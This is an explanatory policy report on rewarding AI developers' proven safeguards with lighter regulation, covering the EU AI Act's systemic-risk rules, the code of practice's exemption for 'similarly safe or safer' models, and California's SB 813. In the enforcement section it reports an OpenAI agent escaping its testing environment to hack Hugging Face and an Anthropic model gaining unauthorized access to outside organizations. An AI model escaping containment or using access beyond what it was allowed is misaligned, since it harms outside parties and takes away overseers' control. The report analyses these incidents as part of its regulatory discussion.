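# Rewarding demonstrated AI safeguards with lighter regulation: the incentive case and the objections

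## What does it mean to reward safeguards with lighter regulation?

Mitigation credit is any reduction in regulatory duties or legal exposure that an AI developer earns by showing that its safeguards work. The idea is a response to the European Union's AI Act of 2024 and newer statutes in California, New York and Illinois, which require developers of the most powerful AI models to assess the dangers, write safety plans and report serious incidents. Whether a developer has these duties depends mainly on how much computation went into its model and hardly at all on how well the developer has contained it, which supporters of mitigation credit want to change.

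Proposals of this kind have attracted interest in the United States partly because mandates have had little success there. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the think tank CSIS that runs to June 2026, describes the federal government as actively opposing state attempts to regulate frontier AI (the most capable models of the day). In *Catalytic Regulation* (2026), the law professor Yonathan Arbel argued that rewards stand a better chance in that climate because no senator has to defend a restriction on American companies.

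### Why the law counts computation

Training an AI model means running it over a lot of data and adjusting its weights, the numerical parameters that determine its output. Training compute is the total number of operations this takes, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100 chip, running for a week at its rated speed of 312 trillion operations a second, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Reaching 10²⁵ FLOP in a week would therefore take roughly 53,000 such chips.

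A training-compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which extra legal duties apply. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model, one that can competently perform many distinct tasks, poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California, New York and Illinois set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP and apply their main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

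Regulators have practical reasons to like training compute as a measure. Bigger training runs tend to yield more capable models, which can do more damage. A developer can estimate the compute before training begins, and the company that rents out the chips can confirm it without seeing any trade secrets. Compute is also expensive, so a compute threshold mostly spares small firms.

Training compute is a crude measure of danger, as its defenders agree. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) treats it as a less direct indicator of risk than a model's capabilities, which are themselves an imperfect guide. Developers can also reach frontier performance while staying below the compute threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways to do this, including fine-tuning a smaller model and using more compute when the model answers a question. Heim and Koessler want regulators to use the threshold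 only as a first filter, to identify models for closer examination, and to base developers' obligations on that examination. They would still let regulators impose precautions based on compute alone, provided that regulators can lift them later if they prove unnecessary. This is close to mitigation credit, except that mitigation credit would also go to a model that is dangerous in itself but well contained.

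A fixed compute threshold covers more models each year, since the compute used to train large models has grown about fourfold annually. CSIS, drawing on estimates by the research group Epoch AI, counted three models above 10²⁶ FLOP in May 2026 and around fifteen more between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Decisions about who deserves lighter regulation will therefore soon affect far more than a handful of companies.

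Crossing a threshold triggers up to five kinds of duty. The table compares the duties in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* with the EU's, which Smith, Stanley and colleagues (2024) summarize in *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk*.

| Duty | EU AI Act (above 10²⁵ FLOP) | Illinois (above 10²⁶ FLOP and $500 million revenue) |
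|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Test the model by state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attacks on it | Assess whether the model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk |
| Risk reports | Assess and mitigate systemic risks | Publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a summary of its risk assessments |
| Security | Protect the model and its physical infrastructure | Follow stated practices to protect unreleased weights |
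| Incident reporting | Report serious incidents "without undue delay" | Report within 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Audit | None in the Act itself | Hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 |

The audit is the newest of these obligations. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Illinois became the first state to require one when its governor signed the act on July 6, 2026. Neither the auditor nor the developer may hold a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires published frameworks, risk assessments and incident reports but leaves outside audits optional (Goodwin, 2025). In the EU, a provider that breaks the rules for general-purpose models risks a fine of 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million,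 whichever is higher. A credit could reduce these obligations and penalties.

### From capability to residual risk

A safeguard is a technical measure or procedure that lowers the chance that an AI model causes harm. Examples include filters that block dangerous requests, systems that watch for suspicious accounts, and security measures that protect the model's weights from theft. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes such measures as useful but imperfect, because developers still cannot fully prevent their models from doing even well-known and plainly harmful things, such as giving instructions for a crime.

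If a model can explain step by step how to grow a dangerous pathogen, it has that capability however carefully its developer controls access. The risk before safeguards is the expected harm if anyone could ask and get an answer. It depends on the capability, how many people would try, and how much the answer would add to what they could find elsewhere. (Illinois's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information already public in much the same form.) Residual risk is the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place.

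It is hard to measure how much safeguards reduce a model's risk. Suppose that 200 people a year would try to misuse the pathogen model and that its filters stop 190 of them. If everyone posed the same risk, the filters would have removed 95 percent of it. But the ten who get through are probably the most skilled and persistent, and so the most likely to act on the answer, which means the expected harm may have fallen by much less.

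Residual risk can also jump if a model's weights are stolen or published. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball (2025) notes that anyone who holds the weights can remove the model's safeguards, often with very little computation. The risk can then return most of the way to its level without safeguards.

The Illinois act also moves from capability to residual risk, though it does not use the term. A large developer must describe in its framework how it tests for dangerous capabilities, applies mitigations based on the results, and reviews whether those mitigations are adequate before releasing the model. But the act attaches no consequence to a good result, so a developer whose review finds almost no remaining danger still owes the full set of reports and the yearly audit.

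### Four forms of credit

A credit would attach that consequence. Lawmakers could create one by moving a model to a lighter legal class, waiving or simplifying particular duties, protecting the developer from lawsuits, or offering money and government contracts. The example of an imaginary developer, Pellam, shows how much these options differ. Pellam earns $800 million a year, sells in Europe and Illinois, and has trained a model on 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so every duty in the table applies to it. The model has enough biological knowledge to be dangerous. Pellam has added filters, monitors accounts and guards the weights. Over six weeks, outside testers extracted a dangerous answer in three of 5,000 attempts.

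The most ambitious request Pellam could make is for a lighter legal class. It would have to prove that, with safeguards in place, the model as a whole no longer poses the sort of risk for which the heavier class exists. Three failures in 5,000 would not be enough to prove this, because they concern only biology, and a regulator would want comparable evidence on cyberattacks and on whether the model might evade human control. Under EU law, Pellam would drop all the systemic-risk duties and keep only the documentation, copyright policy and training-data summary that the law generally expects of general-purpose models. The EU already lets a provider contest the systemic-risk class with evidence such as benchmark results, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) explains, though the duties stay in force during the review.

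A developer that asks for relief from a single duty has less to prove. Suppose Pellam releases a slightly improved version of a model that outside experts examined three months ago. If it shows that the two models are alike and that the earlier one was safe enough, it can skip a second outside evaluation, but its security and incident-reporting duties remain. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice contains a similar exception. The SANDBOX Act, a bill that Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025, proposed a broader American version. Developers would apply to modify or waive regulations that impede their work, as Mitchell reported in *Senate Commerce Chair Cruz releases AI 'sandbox' bill* (2025), and a White House office would coordinate the agencies' responses.

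Protection from lawsuits works differently, since Pellam benefits only after something has gone wrong. In Ball's scheme, a government commission licenses private bodies, called independent verification organizations (IVOs), to set safety standards and certify the developers that meet them. Pellam would volunteer for certification, pass an audit each year, and receive a safe harbor, a legal rule that protects a firm if it meets stated conditions. If a customer then got past the filters and used the model to defraud thousands of people, the victims' suit against Pellam would fail. Pellam would lose the protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the IVO revoked its certificate. Ball would also leave Pellam open to suit if its model escaped from a test environment and began defrauding strangers, because no customer would have misused it.

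Legislators can also write the protection as an affirmative defense, a fact that Pellam would have to prove in court to defeat or reduce the claim. California's SB 813 was an early attempt to tie legal protection to certification. The conditions for protection matter more than what it is called. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a bill separate from the audit law, a developer would not be liable for disasters that kill or seriously injure 100 people or more, or do $1 billion in damage, if it did not cause them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol, followed it and issued a transparency report. Pellam could meet these conditions without showing that any of its filters work. OpenAI backed the bill and Anthropic opposed it, Fortune (2026) reported. A year earlier, OpenAI had suggested a federal arrangement in which companies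 that volunteered their models for government review could gain liability protection and relief from state rules, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

A safe harbor can also protect a developer from regulators' penalties, which are separate from victims' claims. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a version that would reduce or cancel penalties for a developer that discovers its own violation through systematic auditing, discloses it promptly and fixes it. Under this version, Pellam would benefit from proving that it caught its own failure.

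Financial rewards and procurement preference fit the definition of mitigation credit only loosely, because they leave every duty in place, but a government would grant them on the same kind of evidence. Arbel proposes a tax credit for safety research, modeled on the one that drew American drug companies toward rare diseases after 1983. To claim it, Pellam would have to prove that it spent the money on safety rather than on making the model more capable, but not that the research succeeded. Arbel also suggests a tax break for customers, perhaps 10 percent of what they pay for certified AI services, and priority in federal purchasing for firms that lead on safety. For those, Pellam would need evidence about the product, such as its resistance to adversarial inputs. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), an economic model of AI suppliers and the firms that buy from them, finds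 that subsidies raise both safety investment and profits but need public funds, whereas audits and fines raise investment but reduce profits.

### The claims and the worries

Supporters claim that credit for safeguards would draw investment into them. Arbel thinks the leading laboratories have plenty of capital but allocate too little to safeguards, and cites OpenAI, which promised its safety team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured and later left the team with 1 or 2 percent. Supporters also expect duties to match real risk more closely if regulators count the risk that remains after safeguards as well as the size of a training run. They also want relief for careful developers, who now bear the same compliance costs as careless ones.

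Critics worry that a legal reward for looking safe gives developers another reason for safety-washing, a term modeled on greenwashing that means presenting a product or company as safer than it is. They also doubt that anyone outside the company can check its claims. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds limited evidence on how well safeguards work across real uses, and wide variation in how much developers disclose about them. Finally, critics worry that if Pellam can choose among several IVOs, it may choose the least demanding one, and the others may lower their standards to keep their customers. Ball, who favors competition among certifiers, anticipates this "race to the bottom" and would let the government revoke the license of any certifier that overlooks violations.

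## Does European law lighten duties for safer models?

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer cannot get its model out of the systemic-risk class by proving that the model is well contained. But it can skip some of that class's duties when it releases a model no more dangerous than one it has already assessed in full. These rules come from two 2025 documents on applying the Act: guidelines from the European Commission, the EU's executive, and a voluntary code of practice that independent experts drafted.

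### How a model enters the class

Article 51 of the Act puts a general-purpose model in the systemic-risk class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model that crosses the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold is presumed to have them. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if it judges the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent.

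Article 52 gives the provider (the company that puts the model on the European market) two weeks to notify the European Commission once the model crosses the threshold or the provider learns that it will. Under the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), providers should estimate their training compute before the main training run starts, since they have to budget for it anyway. A company planning a run of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP will therefore often have to give notice before the model exists.

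Article 52(2) lets the provider argue, when it submits the notice, that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of "its specific characteristics". The provider bears the burden of proof. Before rejecting the argument, the Commission must send a draft decision and hear the provider's reply. If the Commission accepts the argument, the systemic-risk duties end when the provider learns of the decision. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially or the original information proves misleading, and the Commission can then classify the model as posing systemic risk again.

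A provider's best argument is that its model is weaker than the training compute suggests. If training is not finished, the provider can submit forecasts of benchmark results, and the Commission strongly advises adding details such as the model's size, training data and expected use of tools. The Commission compares the model with the most advanced models at the time of notification, so a model that would have counted as high-impact in 2024 might not in 2026. But the Commission also considers how far the model's training compute exceeds the threshold.

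### Why safeguards do not count

In paragraph 40 of the guidelines, the Commission rejects the argument that one of the most capable models can stay out of the systemic-risk class because its safeguards have removed the risk. It considers existing or planned mitigations "not suitable grounds" for exclusion because such a model still poses systemic risks, which the provider must continuously assess and mitigate. The provider can count the same safeguards toward its duty to mitigate risk under Article 55, which is one of the duties that come with the classification.

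There is a good case for this position. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities, and a filter on a model's answers leaves those capabilities in place. Also, Article 55 obliges a provider to keep its safeguards working. If Pellam, the imaginary developer, left the class because of its filters, Article 55 would no longer require it to test them, report serious incidents or protect the weights. Those are the duties that would reveal or prevent a failure of the safeguards.

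The Commission could have dealt with part of this problem by accepting Pellam's filters as one of the facts behind a decision and requiring a new notification if Pellam weakened them. But filters can also fail because attackers improve, and Pellam might not notice once it had stopped testing. Also, a provider that gives notice before training has only plans to show. The Act does allow the Commission to reassess models it designated itself, from six months after the designation, if there are new reasons to do so. The guidelines do not specify whether safeguards could be such a reason, though the reasoning in paragraph 40 suggests that they could not.

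Paragraph 40 is an interpretation, and a court could reject it. Article 52(2) refers to a model's "specific characteristics" without mentioning safeguards, so a provider could argue that a model's trained refusal to answer dangerous questions is one of its characteristics. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. Until the Court rules, the guidelines determine how the Commission will enforce the Act.

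Recital 111 of the Act, however, which explains the law's purpose but does not create duties, allows for thresholds and benchmarks that take into account how a provider will place a model on the market or how many users it may affect. The manner of release is partly a matter of safeguards, since only a company that keeps the weights private can monitor users and cut them off. The Commission can adjust the thresholds through a delegated act, a type of regulation that it adopts under authority from the legislature. It could, for instance, keep 10²⁵ FLOP for models with downloadable weights and set a higher figure for models that customers reach only through a monitored service. That would be a crude form of mitigation credit, but the Commission would not have to judge each company's filters.

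It can also be hard to distinguish a less capable model from a safeguarded one. Suppose Pellam removes dangerous biology papers from its training data, so that the model never learns the material. The guidelines let Pellam cite data curation as a fact bearing on the model's capabilities, but the code of practice lists the filtering of training data as a safety mitigation. Pellam's argument would probably still fail, because a model that knows little about pathogens can match the most advanced models in everything else. A provider that filtered much more heavily might have a plausible argument.

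The classification rule rewards a developer for staying behind the frontier or below the threshold. Better safeguards do not change a model's class, but they can determine whether it may be released, because developers that sign the code promise to release a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. For the developer of a dangerous model, permission to sell it is worth far more than relief from paperwork. But the developer has to define and justify the criteria for acceptable risk, and it gets no further reward under this commitment for going well beyond them.

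### The exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models

Inside the class, the relief comes from the code. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), companies that sign the code can follow it to show that they comply with the Act, which takes less administrative work than other methods. The Commission lists 21 full signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

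That chapter, written by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues for the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, sets out the exemption in its Appendix 2. A company compares a new model with a "safe reference model" one risk at a time, so the new model may qualify for relief on some risks but not others. The code names four risks that every signatory must consider: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

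A reference model must normally have gone through the full risk assessment and been found to have acceptable risks, and the AI Office (the part of the Commission that enforces these rules) must have received the report on it. The company must also know the reference model well. Under the code, the company is presumed to know its own models well, but for another firm's model it must have access to everything needed for a full assessment, including the weights. There must also be no other reasonable grounds to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

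The new model then has to pass three tests:

1. The company foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm in question.
2. On relevant, up-to-date benchmarks that are quick to run, the new model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error. The company may disregard a minor gain in capability that does not materially increase the risk.
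3. The company knows of no difference in design, capabilities, tendencies, tools or safeguards that it could reasonably expect to increase the risk materially.

For the benchmarks and the comparison of characteristics, the company must leave a safety margin for measurement errors and missing information. A model that passes all three is "similarly safe or safer", and its developer owes less:

| Duty under the code | Fully assessed model | Similarly safe or safer model |
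|---|---|---|
| Evaluation by independent outsiders before release | Yes, unless the company searches and finds nobody qualified | No |
| Free access for outside evaluators after release | Yes | No |
| Report to the AI Office | Yes | Yes, with reasons why the model passes the tests |
| Updated report every six months | Yes, if it is among the company's most capable models | No, if it passes for every identified risk |
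| Published summary of the report | Yes, where needed to assess or reduce risk | No |
| Security and incident reporting | Yes | Yes |

Companies otherwise have to give outsiders extensive access after release, including access to the model's written reasoning, where available, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Without this access, independent researchers are less likely to find a problem the company missed.

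### A large model and its smaller sibling

Suppose Pellam has fully assessed its large model and found the risks acceptable with its safeguards in place. Outside evaluators have tested the model, and the AI Office has the report. Pellam now trains a smaller model from scratch with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fifth of the computation used for the large one. That is still four times the EU threshold, so without the exemption the smaller model would need its own outside evaluation.

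Pellam applies the same filters and account monitoring to both models. The large model scores 71 percent on the biology benchmarks and the small one scores 52. The small model also scores lower on the tests for loss of control and manipulation, and Pellam can think of no new way for it to cause harm in these three areas. But Pellam trained it heavily on computer code, and it scores 66 percent on the cyberattack benchmarks, while the large model scores 61. Pellam can therefore skip the outside evaluation for the first three risks but must arrange one for cyberattacks. If the small model is among its most capable, Pellam must also keep updating its report every six months, because the exemption from those updates requires a pass on every identified risk.

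Four months after the release, a researcher publishes a reliable way around the large model's biology filters. This gives reasonable grounds to think that the large model's risks are unacceptable, so it loses its status as a safe reference model. Pellam has six months to find another that the small model can match. Otherwise, it must treat the small model as subject to the whole code and complete the work it skipped. The small model can stay on the market in the meantime, unless another duty requires Pellam to act sooner. For instance, a company may have to update its model's report within a reasonable time after a near miss involving a similar model.

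The safeguards on Pellam's large model helped make its risks acceptable. That allowed the model to serve as a reference, so Pellam could skip an evaluation on three risks. This gives developers a reason to do one assessment thoroughly and to carry good safeguards over to later models, since weakening them could forfeit the exemption. But Pellam would get no extra relief for making the small model's filters ten times better than the large one's, and a more capable successor would normally fail the benchmark test however well Pellam guarded it. The exemption therefore mostly helps with smaller related models and minor updates, and offers little or nothing for frontier models, where new safeguards matter most.

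The definition of a reference model also has a gap. A model on the market before the code appeared in July 2025 can serve as one without having gone through the code's full assessment. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* gives providers until August 2027 to comply with the Act for models released before August 2025. A company could thus avoid an outside evaluation of a new model by comparing it with an old one that no outsider had evaluated. The company would still have to know the old model well and have no reason to doubt its safety. Frontier models have improved so much since then that the gap probably matters only for small models.

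The code also exempts a model from the security commitments if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. Stealing the weaker model would give a criminal little that was not already free. This ties the duty to real risk, but a developer gains the exemption because another company published a stronger model, not because of any safeguard of its own.

### Credit for a better method

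In recital (f) of the code, Samwald and colleagues say that if a developer can demonstrate equal or better safety or security through a different, more efficient method, that method should be recognized as an advance in the state of the art and considered for wider use. The developer still has a duty to achieve the result.

The security rules put this into practice by letting a company replace the specific measures they list, such as encrypting a model's weights in storage and transit, with others that achieve the same objective, if it justifies the change in its report. If Pellam invents a cheaper way to protect its weights, it keeps the savings. The incentive is weaker for a method that is better but more expensive, because the code generally requires companies to use at least the state of the art. If Pellam proves that a costly new safeguard works, regulators may come to expect it of every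 company, including Pellam.

### Enforcement since August 2026

These rules have changed little since 2025. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, mainly to postpone duties for high-risk AI systems, add prohibited practices and simplify some requirements (Cooley, 2026). According to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendments rolled back nothing already in force. The 10²⁵ FLOP threshold and the systemic-risk duties had applied since August 2025. When enforcement began on August 2, 2026, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) still referred companies to the guidelines and the code.

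The Commission can now demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, order corrective measures and impose fines (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, with additional questions on Article 55 for providers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) instead dates the requests to September 1 and says more than 30 companies received them. In October, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). External evaluation is the most important duty that Appendix 2 waives, so the companies' answers may show how often they rely on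 the exemption.

Two incidents from the summer have become the first real test of the Act. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, Constantin reported, citing Euronews. A Commission spokesman had already warned in September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In November the Commission asked the two companies how many incidents there had been and how they had changed their safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

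It is unclear whether the Act covers such incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in research or development before they reach the market, and some lawyers argue that this places internal testing outside the Act. The Commission reads the Act more broadly. Under its guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its main training run, and the duties to assess risk and protect the model apply throughout. If the lawyers are right, a developer could fail to contain a model during testing without breaching the duties that apply to the released version.

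The AI Office also has to rely heavily on what companies tell it. A company decides for itself that a model is similarly safe and explains why in its report, without prior approval. Uuk describes an open letter in which three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers objected that the most demanding duties rest on such self-declarations and urged the EU to build the capacity to verify them. That capacity is small. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began. A study by the nonprofit Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. If the EU also lightened duties for frontier models with strong safeguards, the same staff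 would have to judge whether those safeguards worked.

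## What happened when American lawmakers offered legal protection for certified safety?

California lawmakers considered such an offer for about nine months and then withdrew it. The March 2025 version of their bill, SB 813, would have protected anyone sued over a certified AI model from almost every injury claim. Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law under the same number on September 9, 2026, but it treats a safety audit as one piece of evidence among others. Illinois has made outside audits mandatory without offering a reward, and a bipartisan draft in Congress would do the same nationally.

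### The original bargain

SB 813 began as a proposal about how long occupational therapists must keep patient records, according to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). In March 2025 its author, state senator Jerry McNerney, replaced the text with a plan for California's attorney general to designate private bodies that would certify AI models and the applications built on them. The bill first called these bodies "multistakeholder regulatory organizations", and later versions renamed them independent verification organizations (IVOs).

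Any organization could apply to become a certifier by submitting a plan for auditing developers, handling threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and dealing with certified companies that later broke the rules. The attorney general would weigh the plan and the staff's qualifications and independence from the AI industry. The attorney general could not change the plan and had to designate at least one applicant. A designation lasted three years, but the attorney general could revoke it earlier if, for instance, the certifier systematically ignored its own plan or a model it had certified caused significant harm.

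Certification under the bill was voluntary, and it gave defendants an affirmative defense. A defendant sued for personal injury or property damage would win by showing that the model was certified when the injury happened, except in cases of intentional misconduct. Suppose an engineer at Pellam, the imaginary developer, turns off account monitoring for maintenance and forgets to turn it back on. Three weeks later, a criminal uses the model to shut down a hospital's computers. The injured patients would lose their suit once Pellam produced its certificate. Under Ball's private-governance proposal, they could at least have argued that Pellam was reckless or grossly negligent.

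The bill's sponsor (in California, the outside group that promotes a bill) was Fathom. According to *SB 813* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for an April hearing, Fathom hoped to become a certifier itself and thought that only a handful of organizations were likely to qualify. A group of academics and civil-society experts also supported the bill, arguing that independent experts could update safety standards faster than a government agency.

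Business groups and consumer advocates both opposed the bill. TechNet, a technology trade association, wanted California to rely on established standards bodies and feared that the certifiers would leave out the industry's expertise. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that the bill didn't define terms such as "heightened care" and "significant harm". The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent injured people, objected to the defense itself. They pointed out that a company could already tell a court it had followed good safety standards, and argued that its victims should not lose their rights if those standards were poor.

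### Would immunity make developers careless?

The California Senate Judiciary Committee sided with the consumer advocates on this point. Under California law, people and companies must pay for injuries they cause by failing to take ordinary care. That gives a company a financial incentive to test its products, fix problems and watch for new ones. The committee argued that a certified developer would lose this incentive and do little beyond what its certifier checked.

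The committee gave the example of a company that buys certified software for self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could recover nothing from the company or the developer. Companies would even have a reason not to look for dangers, since knowing about them might make their conduct look intentional.

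The March 2025 defense would weaken Pellam's financial incentive to take precautions, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose Pellam could spend $2 million a year on better monitoring that would cut the yearly chance of a $500 million accident from 2 percent to 1 percent. The monitoring would prevent $5 million of expected harm a year, so a court might well find Pellam careless for going without it. In that case, skipping the monitoring would leave Pellam with an expected bill of $10 million a year (2 percent of $500 million), and it would do better to buy it. With the defense, Pellam's expected bill would be zero either way, so it would buy the monitoring only if its certifier or customers insisted.

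But liability is a weaker motive than this suggests, especially for the worst disasters. A company cannot pay out more than it has, so Pellam, with $800 million in revenue, would lose no more from a $50 billion accident than from a $5 billion one. Victims also have to trace the harm to a particular model and prove that its developer was careless, which may be impossible if a criminal used several models and left no records. Finally, courts decide after the fact how careful a developer should have been, and the developer may not be able to predict their decision.

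Supporters of the bill thought certification could do better. California law requires ordinary care, whereas the bill required certifiers to verify "heightened care" and adherence to best practices both before and after release. A certifier could also examine a developer before anyone got hurt. On this view, the defense was an incentive for developers to accept a higher standard voluntarily. Fathom still described the plan as a way to align legal risk with business incentives when it defended a later version of the bill.

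The bill, however, gave up liability without securing the higher standard. It did not define heightened care, and it left certifiers to propose their own ways of measuring it. If a certifier required less care than a court would have, the defense would have made the public less safe. The committee also feared that certifiers would compete by lowering their standards. And the defense would have protected companies that no certifier had examined, such as the one with the self-driving cars, without any check on how much care they took.

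The committee probably went too far in suggesting that a certified developer would have little economic reason to keep looking for risks. A certifier had to specify in its plan which updates required a new certification, and it had to withdraw the certificate from a model that no longer met its requirements. A developer that valued the defense would therefore have had reason to keep satisfying its certifier. But it would have had little legal reason to fix a danger the certifier did not look for, and new AI models often have dangers that nobody anticipated.

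Three of the advocacy groups opposing SB 813 made a simpler suggestion, that lawmakers require developers to submit to regulation, as they do for makers of other products that can cause great harm. That would keep both the higher standard and the liability. It would have been hard to win support for this in California at the time. In 2024 Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, which would have required safeguards for powerful models, partly because it covered only the most expensive models and ignored smaller ones that might be just as dangerous. The committee described SB 1047 as a floor for AI safety and SB 813 as a ceiling, because under SB 813 developers would do just enough to keep their certificates.

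### From immunity to a presumption

McNerney agreed to replace the defense with a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken due care, and the committee approved the amended bill 10–0 on April 29, 2025. The other side could overcome the presumption with admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. The clause protected only developers, so the company with the self-driving cars would have had to defend its own conduct.

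In the hospital case, the patients could have proved that Pellam's monitoring was off for three weeks and still lost under the March version. The same proof would have overcome the presumption under the amended version, and the court would then have decided in the usual way whether Pellam was careless.

The presumption might have been worth very little to Pellam. People who sue for negligence already have to prove that the defendant was careless, so a presumption of care that disappears when they produce their evidence hardly changes their task. It would have helped even less against a claim that the model was a defective product, since such claims can succeed without proof of carelessness. The original defense, by contrast, covered every kind of claim for injury or property damage. A legislature that wanted something in between could have required unusually strong evidence to overcome the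 presumption, or kept the original defense but excluded gross negligence.

The amended bill stalled in the Senate Appropriations Committee in May 2025. In its cost estimate, the committee warned that the presumption could lead to more lawsuits and make them more complicated, with each day in court costing about $10,500.

### The reward disappears

When McNerney revived the bill in January 2026, it no longer included the presumption. A new state commission would designate the IVOs, which would still have to ensure heightened care and certify models. The provisions listed in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) gave certified developers no protection in court. TechNet now complained that the plan "lacks clear incentives". The Senate passed the bill 31–7.

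In June, McNerney amended the bill to distinguish developers that only obeyed the law from those that did more. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes two levels of standards the commission would write. A "minimum compliance standard" would test whether an AI system met California's legal requirements. An "advanced safety standard" would test whether it substantially exceeded them, followed emerging best practices and achieved demonstrable results. Ordinary auditors could check the minimum standard, while IVOs would specialize in the advanced one. The commission would also have to consider whether a system's remaining risk was appropriate given its uses and the severity of possible harm.

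This was a plausible basis for mitigation credit, because the state would have had an official way to recognize unusually good safeguards. But the bill gave developers no legal advantage for meeting the advanced standard. The Alliance for Secure AI, which supported the bill, thought developers would gain credibility by being able to prove they had exceeded the minimum. The Chamber of Commerce doubted that a seven-member commission could have the expertise to set standards for everything from health care to cybersecurity.

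In July, the Assembly committee and McNerney agreed that in lawsuits claiming an AI system had caused harm, an audit carried out to the commission's standards would be "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. This clause stayed in the bill, but on August 24 McNerney removed the commission and the two levels of standards, whose continuing cost the Assembly Appropriations Committee had estimated at probably tens of millions of dollars. Six days later, the Assembly passed the bill 67–6 and the Senate approved the changes without a dissenting vote.

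| Version of SB 813 | Who does the checking | What it means in an injury suit |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Private certifiers chosen by the attorney general | A complete defense, except for intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | The same, under minimum rules set by the attorney general | The developer is presumed careful until contrary evidence appears |
| January 2026 | IVOs chosen by a new state commission | No stated effect |
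| July 2026 | Auditors and IVOs using the commission's two levels of standards | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |
| September 2026 (enacted) | IVOs chosen by an existing state agency | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |

By the end, the active supporters were Fathom, the advocacy group Encode and Anthropic, and the active opponent was the Business Software Alliance. Anthropic argued that developers need outside experts to "check the homework", and that IVOs could examine a model's dangerous capabilities directly, whereas ordinary AI audits look at a company's internal controls.

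### What a developer gains from assessment now

Under the enacted law, the Government Operations Agency chooses the IVOs and has until January 1, 2028 to write the criteria. An IVO must show that it has enough technical expertise and is independent of the companies it assesses. It may charge them market rates, but its fee may not depend on the result. The law doesn't require developers to hire an IVO, and it expressly rules out making an audit a condition of developing or selling AI. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) refers to California's "new audit requirements", but the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls the framework voluntary.

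So the only legal benefit left for a developer is the clause on evidence, and it is small. As the Consumer Attorneys said in 2025, courts could already consider a company's safety practices. The clause confirms that an audit carries some weight as evidence, but it does not reduce what victims can recover or change who has to prove what.

The clause can also work against a developer. It makes the fact that an audit took place relevant, without mentioning whether the result was good. Pellam could point to its audit as a sign of care. But if the auditor had warned that monitoring sometimes stayed off after maintenance, the injured patients would want the jury to see that warning. A developer that expects a bad report might therefore prefer not to request an audit.

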